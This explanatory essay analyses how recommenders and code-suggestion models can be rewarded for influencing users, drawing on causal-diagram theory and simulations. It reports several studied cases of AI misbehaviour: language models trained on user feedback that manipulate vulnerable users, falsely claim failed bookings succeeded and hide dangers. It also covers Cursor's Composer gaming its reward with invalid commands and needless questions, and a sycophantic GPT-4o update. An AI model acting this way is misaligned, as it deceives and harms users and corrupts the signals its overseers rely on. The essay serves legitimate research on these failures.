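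In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a learner moves into a copy, and a share q of the learners who might have used that copy last cooperate. The learner can expect a reward of q − 1/2 if it defects and q − 1 if it cooperates. Defectors are half a point ahead whatever q is, so selection favors them. Cooperating also raises a rival's score, which puts the cooperator further behind.

Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time, because a learner's present action was no longer correlated with the state it found. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time, possibly because a learner in such a small group often takes over from its own copy, which restores some of the correlation.

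Swapping failed on the simulated news site. It had no significant effect on the shift when the researchers used population-based training, and without that training it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. The 20 recommenders were enough for the method to work in principle with an interval of 10, but the copies of the site came to have different users, so a recommender that had adapted to one copy could be wrong for the next. Suggestion models would face the same difficulty if their users had formed different habits.

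Another possible reason is that much of the shift on the site came from ordinary recommendations, and hiding an incentive doesn't stop changes that occur without it.

### Recent work on steering users

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of these experiments in 2025 or 2026, on a suggestion model or any other system. But recent papers examine related problems with language models.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies models trained to satisfy a mixed group of users, some of whom are at fault in the situations they describe. Training made the models more willing to endorse everyone, including people who had explicitly asked for the opposite. In another setup, the models learned to single out susceptible users. Earlier research had found that models could do this when users' traits were visible. The experiments didn't test whether the models would make users easier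 to please later.

The closest successor is a theoretical paper, *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), which shows how a chatbot can raise its success rate by changing which tasks people bring to it. This covariate shift in requests can happen even if the same people keep using the product.

In Li's example, two models each help 100 users write a routine email, and 90 percent of the drafts from each are usable. The stronger model writes an excellent draft 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the weaker one. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get an ordinary usable one return with another routine request, and the rest leave. On difficult requests, the stronger model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the weaker one 30 percent.

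| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first round | 90% | 90% |
| Routine requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Success in the second round | 72.2% | 83.3% |

The stronger model is at least as good at every task, but it has a lower success rate because users trust it with harder tasks. Given the same second-round requests as the weaker model, it would have had a success rate 4.4 percentage points higher. The harder requests lowered its success rate by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind after rounding. An outer loop that selected for overall success would therefore keep the weaker model.

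Li recommends reporting success separately for each important kind of request, which would expose this problem. A single overall rate would also reward a chatbot for ending its replies with offers of easy follow-up tasks.

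## The user tampering argument

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to care only about the present step. Designers of recommender systems often want the reverse, and use reinforcement learning so that a recommendation gets credit for what the user does later. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that this can give a recommender a reason to change its users' minds. *User tampering* is their name for changing a user's preferences or opinions as a means to higher reward later. (A revised version followed in 2023, with the authors' names in the other order.)

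"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" uses a causal diagram to show how a recommender could increase its reward by changing its users. It then presents a simulation in which a recommender learns to do this.

### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the quantities that the decision-maker tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y or, if Y is a decision, that the decision-maker knows X when making it. Arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time, such as a person's opinion, needs a new circle at each step.

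Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out what a decision-maker might gain by controlling. One of their examples is a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. Imagine that a user sees the post the recommender actually chose, but holds the opinions that a different post would have given them. If this swap changes the expected number of clicks, the recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions. For a decision-maker with utility U and some variable X, the condition is

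E[ U, with X as decision d would have made it ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some decision d, and it must hold under every optimal policy. The swap separates the clicks that a post gains by changing opinions from the clicks it gains directly.

Everitt and colleagues prove that there is an easy way to check for this. A diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when someone can follow the arrows from the decision to X and from there to a diamond. (The theorem covers a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one.)

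An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and would get more reward by doing so. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one. Even if the diagram allows the goal, the agent may not have it, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the real effect might be zero.

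### From a recommendation to a later click

A recommender records what people click, but not why. Evans and Kasirzadeh imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If both see an article about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click it, even though the recommender's records of the two are identical.

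The diagram therefore needs a circle for the user's hidden preferences. Once it is there, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. One is the way the designers intended:

recommendation → record of clicks → reward

The other goes through the user:

recommendation → preferences at the next step → record of later clicks → later reward

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that designers can't remove either of the arrows connected to the user's preferences. What people read affects what interests them, and a recommender that plans ahead needs data on how its recent recommendations performed.

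They then give two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some step. The path through the user must exist, and using it must pay.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

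Learnable tampering is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive, and exploited tampering is close to a pursued one.

The definition of exploitation covers good influence as well as bad. In the version of the autocomplete example where long completions reduce users' trust, a model with a long horizon chose shorter suggestions to preserve it. The model wouldn't have done so if the style of its suggestions had no effect on users, so by this definition it exploits user tampering, even though it only avoided annoying people. The definition is also too strict to apply literally, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance in some rare situation. A practical test would compare average behavior over many runs.

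### Why this is not reward tampering

One could think of the user as the recommender's reward function, since the user's clicks determine the reward. Everitt, Hutter and their coauthors come close to this view when they suggest that if social media algorithms influence people's emotions to get more likes, present-day systems already tamper with their reward process.

Evans and Kasirzadeh disagree because, in their setup, the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, that the recommender never alters. Users are part of the environment that the rule scores, so a recommender that changes them changes how its environment responds. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this *transition tampering*.

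The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Everitt and colleagues describe a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but can also step on tiles that change how many points diamonds and rocks are worth. An ordinary agent makes both valuable and collects everything. One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. This wouldn't help with a recommender that earns one point per click, because polarizing a user doesn't change that rule. A plan to polarize the user and collect the extra clicks would score just as well with the remedy as without it.

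The paper's other remedies for a changeable reward function assume *privacy*, meaning that whatever the designers want to protect can't directly affect the state of the environment. A user's preferences don't meet this condition, though a number in the agent's own code might, because preferences help determine which clicks enter the record. Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that the remedies don't apply to user tampering.

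The line between reward and environment is partly a modeling choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's changing preferences as a series of different reward functions. In one of its examples, an AI system can turn someone into a conspiracy theorist. The person rates the first exposure at −100 but, having become a believer, rates each later one at +100. If each exposure counts as the person rates it at the time, the total is positive from the third exposure onward. By the person's original preferences, every exposure was bad. Counting clicks hides this disagreement, since a click is worth one point regardless of the user's preferences at the time.

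### The polarization simulation

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns one point. There are five types of user, who begin with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
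|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Articles from the opposing side polarize users. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. The chance can't go above 75 percent. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Nothing else changes anyone, so the centrist can't be polarized.

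The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. Evans and Kasirzadeh trained it with ordinary Q-learning rather than the neural-network version a real platform would need, because the ordinary version provably approaches the best policy. They set the discount factor to 0.999, so a click 30 steps away counted about 97 percent as much as an immediate one.

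They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each type of user. With partisan users, its behavior had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles and used the responses to work out which side the user was on.
2. For the next quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user had only a 10 percent chance of clicking on them.
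3. For the second half, it mostly showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click.

With the centrist, the model chose articles that roughly matched the user's initial preferences. It went through the same three phases with four partisan users who were not part of its training, including two more extreme than any in the table.

The learned policy switched at about the point where polarizing the user further would no longer increase total clicks. Showing a strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average (0.4 minus 0.1), but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 5.5 percent of 0.4, or 0.022. Recovering the loss therefore takes about 14 later left-wing articles. After seven right-wing articles, the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one is about 58 percent, and recovering the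 loss from another right-wing article would take about 15 later articles. In a session of 30, polarizing therefore stops increasing total clicks near the halfway point.

Strictly, the definition of exploitation requires training a second recommender in a world without polarization. The 2021 paper instead infers exploitation from the phase in which the recommender shows users opposing articles. This seems reasonable, because without polarization there would be little reason to keep showing people articles they rarely click on once it is clear which side they are on.

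### How much the recommender gained

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude baseline modeled on a *multi-armed bandit*, a learner that looks for the option with the best immediate payoff. The baseline picks articles at random for the first ten steps, then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. They say the two earned similar total rewards but don't give a figure for the learned policy's gain.

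A rough calculation shows how the recommender and the baseline could end up so close. Suppose the recommender shows a user four left-wing and four centrist articles to find out that they are strongly left-wing, then seven articles to polarize them and 15 to collect clicks. That yields about 11.4 clicks. The baseline can get up to about 11.7, though it will sometimes settle on the wrong source. It also polarizes people by accident, because about a third of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

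Polarizing the user would gain more clicks if the recommender knew the user's side from the start. Showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, while showing 11 right-wing articles and then 19 left-wing ones would get about 14.8. In the simulation, the recommender has to spend time finding out the user's side, which leaves less time to benefit from the polarization.

Evans and Kasirzadeh find the result more worrying because the gap is so small. A policy that wasn't aimed at polarizing users did about as well, yet training produced the polarizing one every time they repeated it. But the result also suggests that a company could give up this kind of influence with little loss in performance. Ognibene's 2026 simulation of compulsive social media use suggests the same, since adding a module that discouraged very long sessions reduced addiction-like behavior without lowering engagement.

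### The same diagram for autocomplete

For a suggestion model, the decision is which suggestion to show. The context is the code around the cursor, and the user's disposition takes the place of political preferences. The path that would make tampering possible is

suggestion → disposition → acceptance of later suggestions → later reward

Most of the arrows in the full diagram are certain, either by design or by definition.

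| Arrow | Status |
|---|---|
| Context → suggestion | Certain, because the model reads the code |
| Suggestion → acceptance | Certain, because the user is responding to that text |
| Acceptance → reward | Certain if engineers reward acceptance |
| Acceptance → next context | Certain, because accepted text becomes part of the file |
| Disposition → acceptance | True by definition, though the size is an empirical matter |
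| Disposition → next disposition | True by definition, because the disposition is what lasts |
| Suggestion → next disposition | Empirical, and nobody has shown that it affects later acceptance |

The case for tampering in autocomplete therefore depends on the last arrow. In the autocomplete example, the slope of H represents its strength.

There is another path to later reward that avoids the disposition altogether:

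suggestion → acceptance → next context → later acceptance → later reward

Suppose a developer accepts a block of repetitive boilerplate. The lines that follow are now easy to predict, so the developer will probably accept more of them. A model with a long horizon could therefore get more suggestions accepted by steering files toward repetitive code, without changing the developer. Evans and Kasirzadeh regard paths that bypass the user's preferences as intended and safe. That is plausible for a recommender, whose state is just a record of clicks, but less so here, because the file is what the developer is trying to write.

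The table has no arrow from disposition to suggestion because the model can't observe the disposition, though it might still infer it. The simulated recommender could treat left-wing and right-wing users differently because it had their click records. A suggestion model with a record of what each developer had accepted could likewise learn who checks carefully. This would be harder for a model with access only to the current code, which might have to use one style that worked on the average user.

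In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An engineer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

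If training credits each suggestion only with its own acceptance, as in Cursor's published example, later rewards drop out of the diagram for that suggestion. The path through the user's lasting disposition then no longer leads to a reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on that disposition. An outer loop that selected models by their long-run results, like the one Krueger and colleagues added, would restore the later reward to the diagram.

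Removing the diamond leaves the arrow from suggestion to disposition in place, so users may still change as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, 2024) analyzes a bandit that assumes users' tastes are fixed, although they drift toward whatever it recommends. The bandit can polarize its users without planning to, especially if it rarely tries anything other than what has worked.

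### Whether tampering pays

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote a polarization rule into their simulation, so the results can't show that recommenders polarize real people. They based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing political views increased polarization, and they acknowledge that it greatly simplifies those findings. They say they wanted to find out whether a learner would use such an effect if it existed, not to model polarization accurately.

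That is a fair answer, and the simulation does show this. But whether the learner uses the effect depends on its size. If each opposing article raised the chance of a later click by 2 percent instead of an average of 5.5 percent, polarizing would lose clicks with every user in the table, even if the recommender started with the first article. The simulated users are also unusually patient and never leave, however many articles they dislike, so seven unwelcome articles in a row lose the recommender only the missed clicks.

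The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues say in *Agent Incentives* that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. Evans and Kasirzadeh nevertheless use the diagram to argue in an appendix that tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for any commercially viable recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. Their reasons are that media companies will always reward engagement and that the point of using reinforcement learning is to plan ahead. They treat a path in the diagram as if it were an instrumental goal. Their own centrist user is a counterexample, because the same diagram applies to that user and there was nothing to gain by tampering.

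The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues analyzes a simplified setting in which a person can be in only two states of mind and can't return to the original one after leaving it. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, by any fixed margin, then influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The autocomplete example behaves similarly, even though its users can recover their old habits. Finding out whether real users satisfy the paper's condition is difficult.

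Another simulation produced a clearer gain than the one in the polarization study. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users with some tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by users' initial tastes, the same recommendations scored −0.08 and 1.99, respectively. The long-term recommender gained engagement by moving users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The short-term one moved them the same way, but less.

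Carroll and colleagues say that they too set up their experiment so that the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. They also model users as less resistant than some people may be. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, studies users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, doing so leaves these users better off, even though they consume less. A developer who turns off autocomplete for an hour to stay in practice is doing much the same thing.

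Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice. Measuring it is hard because a person's feed can change for a long time even if their tastes don't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign promoted one category of content. The recommender had rarely shown that category to some users, so it had little data on whether they liked it. Their responses to the campaign supplied that data, which changed their feeds in the long run. Someone who looked only at the feeds could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

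## Training that scores each suggestion by itself

The recommender in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation could credit an article for a click that came 30 steps later. Most companies that have described how they train suggestion models use much shorter horizons. They score each suggestion separately, by what the user did with it or by an automated grader's rating.

Training that scores each suggestion by itself rewards a model for getting the current suggestion accepted by any means that works, including flattery and false confidence. It does not reward the model for making users more accepting later, unless the training logs combine users who have spent a long time with different versions of the model.

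### Fine-tuning on accepted text

The simplest way to learn from acceptances is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write more text like the suggestions that users accepted. Each accepted suggestion a, made in code context s, moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a | s), and rejected suggestions have no effect.

The update takes the collected text as fixed, just as plain retraining does. But the current model wrote that text and users picked out the part they liked, so their reactions affect what the next model learns. If users accept suggestion a with probability q(a, s), a new model that exactly reproduces the accepted text has

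new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) · q(a, s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that users accept a certain completion 30 percent of the time when it is bare code, and 40 percent of the time when a confident comment sits above it. A model that starts by offering each version half the time will find the comment in four-sevenths of the accepted text, or 57 percent. Each further round multiplies the odds by 4/3, so after ten rounds the model adds the comment about 95 percent of the time. The code underneath hasn't changed at all.

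Fine-tuning on accepted text therefore rewards same-step influence. A small fine-tuning step is identical to a policy gradient step with a reward of 1 for each acceptance and 0 for everything else. Williams and Carroll used a similar method in early versions of their experiments on manipulation, fine-tuning only on the conversations that simulated users rated highest. It gave much the same results as the method they eventually chose, but learned more slowly and less reliably.

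This method does not reward carry-over influence. If users became careless enough to accept everything twice as often, they would accept the two versions 60 and 80 percent of the time, and the comment would still make up four-sevenths of the accepted text. The doubling cancels out because the method only compares suggestions with each other. In the autocomplete example, the method approaches style 0.3, which is the best style however ready users are to accept suggestions.

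### Predicting acceptance

A filter learns to predict whether users will accept a suggestion. For a logistic regression like the one in early versions of Copilot, each logged suggestion moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(outcome − prediction) · features

where the outcome is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. If the filter predicts 0.3 and the user accepts, the error is 0.7 and the weights move to raise the prediction. The outcome is a fixed number from the log, so the update can only bring the prediction closer to it, and repeated retraining heads for the performatively stable filter.

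How often a company trains the model this way makes little difference. Treutlein and Hudson consider forecasters that learn after every outcome, from batches, or from the average of all their past losses. In all three cases, training pushes the forecaster toward accurate forecasts but not toward outcomes that are easier to forecast.

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, uses two such models. One decides whether to request a suggestion, and the other decides whether to show it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second model raised acceptance rates by 33 to 48 percent in live tests with three programming languages. The share of code that users wrote by accepting completions fell by 10 to 14 percent, although those drops weren't statistically significant. We would expect these results from a filter that withholds mostly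 weak suggestions but also a few good ones.

If the confident comment makes users more likely to accept a suggestion, a good filter will let through more suggestions that include it, but the filter won't be rewarded for any lasting effect on users.

JetBrains also found a sign that scoring suggestions separately misses how one affects the next. Its request model blocked about 20 percent of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent. De Moor and colleagues attribute the gap to completions depending on one another. For example, a user who gets no suggestion may keep typing and trigger another request.

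### What a one-step policy gradient takes as given

Treutlein and Hudson also say that a forecaster trained with policy gradients would approach the performatively *optimal* forecast, the one that scores best after its own influence has taken effect. This seems to conflict with the points above. Cursor trains Tab with policy gradients, so the claim may imply that Tab has an incentive to change its users.

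In the biased coin example, ordinary training treats the result of the toss as fixed and adjusts the forecast to fit it better. A policy gradient instead tries different forecasts and compares their scores. If it tries both the true forecast and the overstated one, it will come to favor the overstated one, which scores slightly better. This doesn't require a model of how forecasts affect the coin, because the scores already include that effect.

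The claim is correct for the coin, whose forecasts influence only their own toss. A suggestion can also influence later ones. Let h be a user's disposition, and let d(s, h) be how often each combination of code and disposition comes up once users have adjusted to the model. Let r(s, h, a) be the average reward for suggestion a in that situation. The long-run average reward is then

J = Σ d(s, h) · π(a | s) · r(s, h, a)

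with the sum running over all codes, dispositions and suggestions. Changing the weights changes π, and over time it also changes d, so the gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π(a | s) ] + E[ r · ∇ log d(s, h) ]

Cursor's published formula contains only the first part, which covers all of a suggestion's effects on its own chance of acceptance. It leaves out the part that measures how the mix of situations and user dispositions shifts as the model changes. Cursor draws its cases from whatever users are doing, so the update treats that mix as fixed.

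So a one-step policy gradient approaches a model that makes optimal use of same-step influence and is stable with respect to the user's disposition, which it takes as given. In the autocomplete example, it settles at style 0.3, as plain retraining does.

Running the loop for years doesn't change this. Each batch comes from users whom earlier versions have affected, but the update never passes credit back to those versions.

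One-step training ignores later losses as well as later gains. Suppose that in the autocomplete example a confident comment immediately raises acceptance by 5 percentage points, but months of such comments make users warier and lower their readiness to accept by 8 points. One-step training will keep the comment because it adds 5 points whatever the users' readiness. Acceptance will rise from 31 to 36 percent, then fall to 28. If the company then removed the comment for a day, acceptance would drop to 23 percent, which would make the comment look indispensable.

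GitHub's newest suggestion model is also trained with a one-step policy gradient, but without live users. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, the model writes eight responses to each recorded editing situation. A grader that combines fixed rules with a large language model passes or fails each response. The update favors responses that score above the average for that situation.

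This training uses users' reactions only through logs collected beforehand. Engineers adjusted the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to agree better with logged acceptances and dismissals, which reduced wrongly failed suggestions by 8.4 percent and wrongly passed ones by 1.1 percent. If users in those logs accepted comments because they sounded confident, the grader might also favor confident comments, and training would then reward the model for writing them. But nothing the model writes during training can make the grader more lenient toward later suggestions.

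### Credit for the suggestions that follow

Cursor's production reward, unlike its published example, also accounts for suggestions that may follow elsewhere in the code. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much credit a suggestion gets for these, but even a small amount makes the reward's horizon a little longer.

The autocomplete example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that each suggestion gets full credit for its own acceptance and for the next k acceptances, and that users close a share λ of the gap in readiness after every suggestion. Adding up the extra readiness, as in the discount calculation, gives

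best x = 0.3 + 0.2 · [1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ]

If a developer sees 30 suggestions per working day and takes three months to close two-thirds of the gap, λ is about 0.0006. With three follow-on suggestions, the best style moves by less than 0.001. Credit that extends over only a few more suggestions covers far too little time to reward a change in habits that takes months.

Attention changes much faster. A developer who has just pressed Tab three times may press it a fourth time without reading. If λ were 0.3 for this effect, the same three follow-on suggestions would move the best style to 0.43, more than halfway to the long-run optimum. Any incentive in Cursor's full reward to make users more accepting is therefore more likely to involve the next few seconds than the next few months. The reward could also favor suggestions that leave the file in a more predictable state, which doesn't require the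 user to change.

GitHub's new model produces similar chains. One response can contain several edits, and the editor stores the later ones so that it can show each as soon as the user accepts the one before. The grader scores the whole sequence, so an early edit gets credit for what follows. But the grader, unlike a user, can't fall into a habit of pressing Tab, so the training can't reward edits for encouraging that habit.

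### Logs that mix users of different versions

One-step training can favor a style because of its long-term effect on users if the logs come from people with different histories. This happened to the company that trained on a year of style 0.3 followed by a year of style 0.5, and the longer style looked better, at 33 percent to 31. The same error arises if half of the users have had one style for a year and half have had the other, and the company pools a month of their logs without recording which style each user had.

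Training then favors the longer style because users who saw it for a year became readier to accept suggestions, even though each reward depends on only one suggestion. If the company had instead shown both styles at random to all of these users, whose average readiness is 33 percent, they would have accepted 33 percent of the shorter suggestions and 31 percent of the longer ones.

Random choice protects against the error because the style of a suggestion then doesn't depend on who receives it. A single model producing fresh data may offer a long or a short completion for the same code, and neither is more likely to reach a trusting user. In pooled logs, by contrast, long completions mostly reach people who have grown used to them. The same kind of correlation led some of Krueger's myopic learners to cooperate.

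How far the error goes depends on where the variety in the logs comes from. Let w be the share of the variation in style that comes from differences between versions that people have used for a long time, with the rest coming from random variation within each version. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the style that looks best is

0.3 + 0.2w

When w is 0, this is the stable style. When w is 1, it is 0.5, the performatively optimal style. A w of 0.5 gives 0.4, about the same as a discount factor of 0.9 gave earlier. Pooling can therefore have the same effect as a long horizon, even though nobody chose one.

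All of this is inferred from the example, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of it on suggestion logs. The effect also isn't always harmful. Pooled logs would show that the confident comment lowers acceptance, because people who had received it for months would accept 28 percent of suggestions and the others 31 percent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related error in Meta's training of the language model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers built models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They found that these predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. A reply could therefore get credit for goodwill created by earlier replies.

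Old logs also have a practical disadvantage. Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one on conversations from the latest model version and the other on conversations from earlier versions. In a live test, the fresh conversations led to 10.6 percent more engagement among active users. This gives companies a commercial reason to prefer fresh data, and fresh data also limits the pooling error.

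JetBrains switches off its existing filters when it collects data for new ones, because the data would otherwise lack the suggestions that the filters predict users will reject. Even so, users who have spent months seeing only the strongest suggestions may keep trusting suggestions for a while after the filters are gone.

### Manipulation with nothing to gain later

A model can learn to manipulate people even without a long horizon. Williams and Carroll showed this by training language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from chatbot users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labeled good or bad.

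In each round, the model held 160 conversations per setting, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these, then repeated the process with the new model. Their 28 settings fell into four groups.

| Type of conversation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned to do |
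|---|---|---|
| Users describe a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| Users share a political opinion | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the dangers |

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It mostly behaved well at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models developed the same problems at all three sizes that Williams and Carroll tried, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

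In the therapy and political conversations, the model wrote one reply and received one rating, so it had no later reward to gain by changing the user. It learned to write whatever made the user rate that reply highly. Williams and Carroll call this *feedback gaming* and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values.

The conversations about trying something harmful are a partial exception. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Since the training scored both replies together, the first one got credit for persuading the user to act, which is carry-over influence with a horizon of two replies. Williams and Carroll acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, because harmful choices don't usually make people happier with their chatbot.

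The models could also single out the 2 percent of users who were open to manipulation. They did so when the background information given to the model described these users as gullible, and also when the only difference was their favorite color. When the two groups started their conversations identically, the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20 percent of conversations with the rest.

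Adding standard safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Williams and Carroll also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The new tactic was harder to detect and avoided the same bad rating.

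These results don't show that short horizons are worse than long ones. Williams and Carroll tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show a significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They suspect that their optimization method wasn't good enough. The experiments also had no real users, so they show what such training can produce when some people reward bad behavior, but not how many people do.

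Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details such as model size and the type of conversation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four types of conversation and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy conversations, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited them more in the conversations about trying something harmful (+0.81) and in the political ones (+0.72).

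Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, including whether the model acted as a therapist and whether it had to infer what kind of user it was talking to. The therapy conversations also offered a harmless way to earn high ratings, which the larger models tended to find.

Eshuijs and colleagues' training method compared five replies to the same message, so it could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produced such replies fairly often. In Williams and Carroll's use of KTO, a rare harmful reply could enter the training data by ranking among the ten best of 160. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own typical output preserves some of its safety training, and that training on examples from elsewhere removes this protection. A suggestion model trained on fresh samples of its own output would have the same protection, but that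 wouldn't stop training from reinforcing something as innocuous as a confident comment, which any model might produce.

### How Composer avoided penalties

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the clearest public case of a model gaming a reward based on live users' responses. For each new checkpoint, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the updated model and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes five hours, which leaves time to collect feedback because most users respond within an hour of an edit.

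The invalid commands mentioned earlier arose because they scored better than attempting a task that would probably fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20 percent chance of success, trying it earns −0.6 on average, whereas a discarded invalid command earns 0. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The clarifying questions were harder to deal with because questions are often useful. The reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the formula.

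Neither trick depended on changing users. Even if experience with Composer never affected how users respond, the invalid command and the question would still avoid the penalty. In the autocomplete example, the gain from style 0.5 would disappear under that condition, because users would never become more willing to accept. Composer exploited the rules that turned behavior into rewards. Its questions may well have annoyed people or taught them to write clearer instructions, but the reward would have favored the questions anyway.

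Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. Each attempt then serves as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for invalid commands, but it would be much less reliable for a model that made users check less, because those users would complain less and keep more of its edits. Cursor's published results for Composer include 2.28 percent more edits that stay in the code and 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and both measures would also improve if users were checking less.

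### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots

The best-known failure of training on user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

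Same-step influence is enough to explain this. People gave a thumbs-up to replies that pleased them, and training produced more such replies. OpenAI hasn't reported that the update made users like flattery more, or that the training would have rewarded the model for changing them in this way.

*CharacterFlywheel* gives the most detailed account so far of why such signals mislead. Meta's engineers trained on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed. They tried predicted thumbs-up as a score, and it agreed well with their main reward model, but they decided against training on it directly. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question because they waited for the final answer, so the score favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the score favored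 flattery too. Meta now uses these predictions only as extra scores when it selects examples for fine-tuning.

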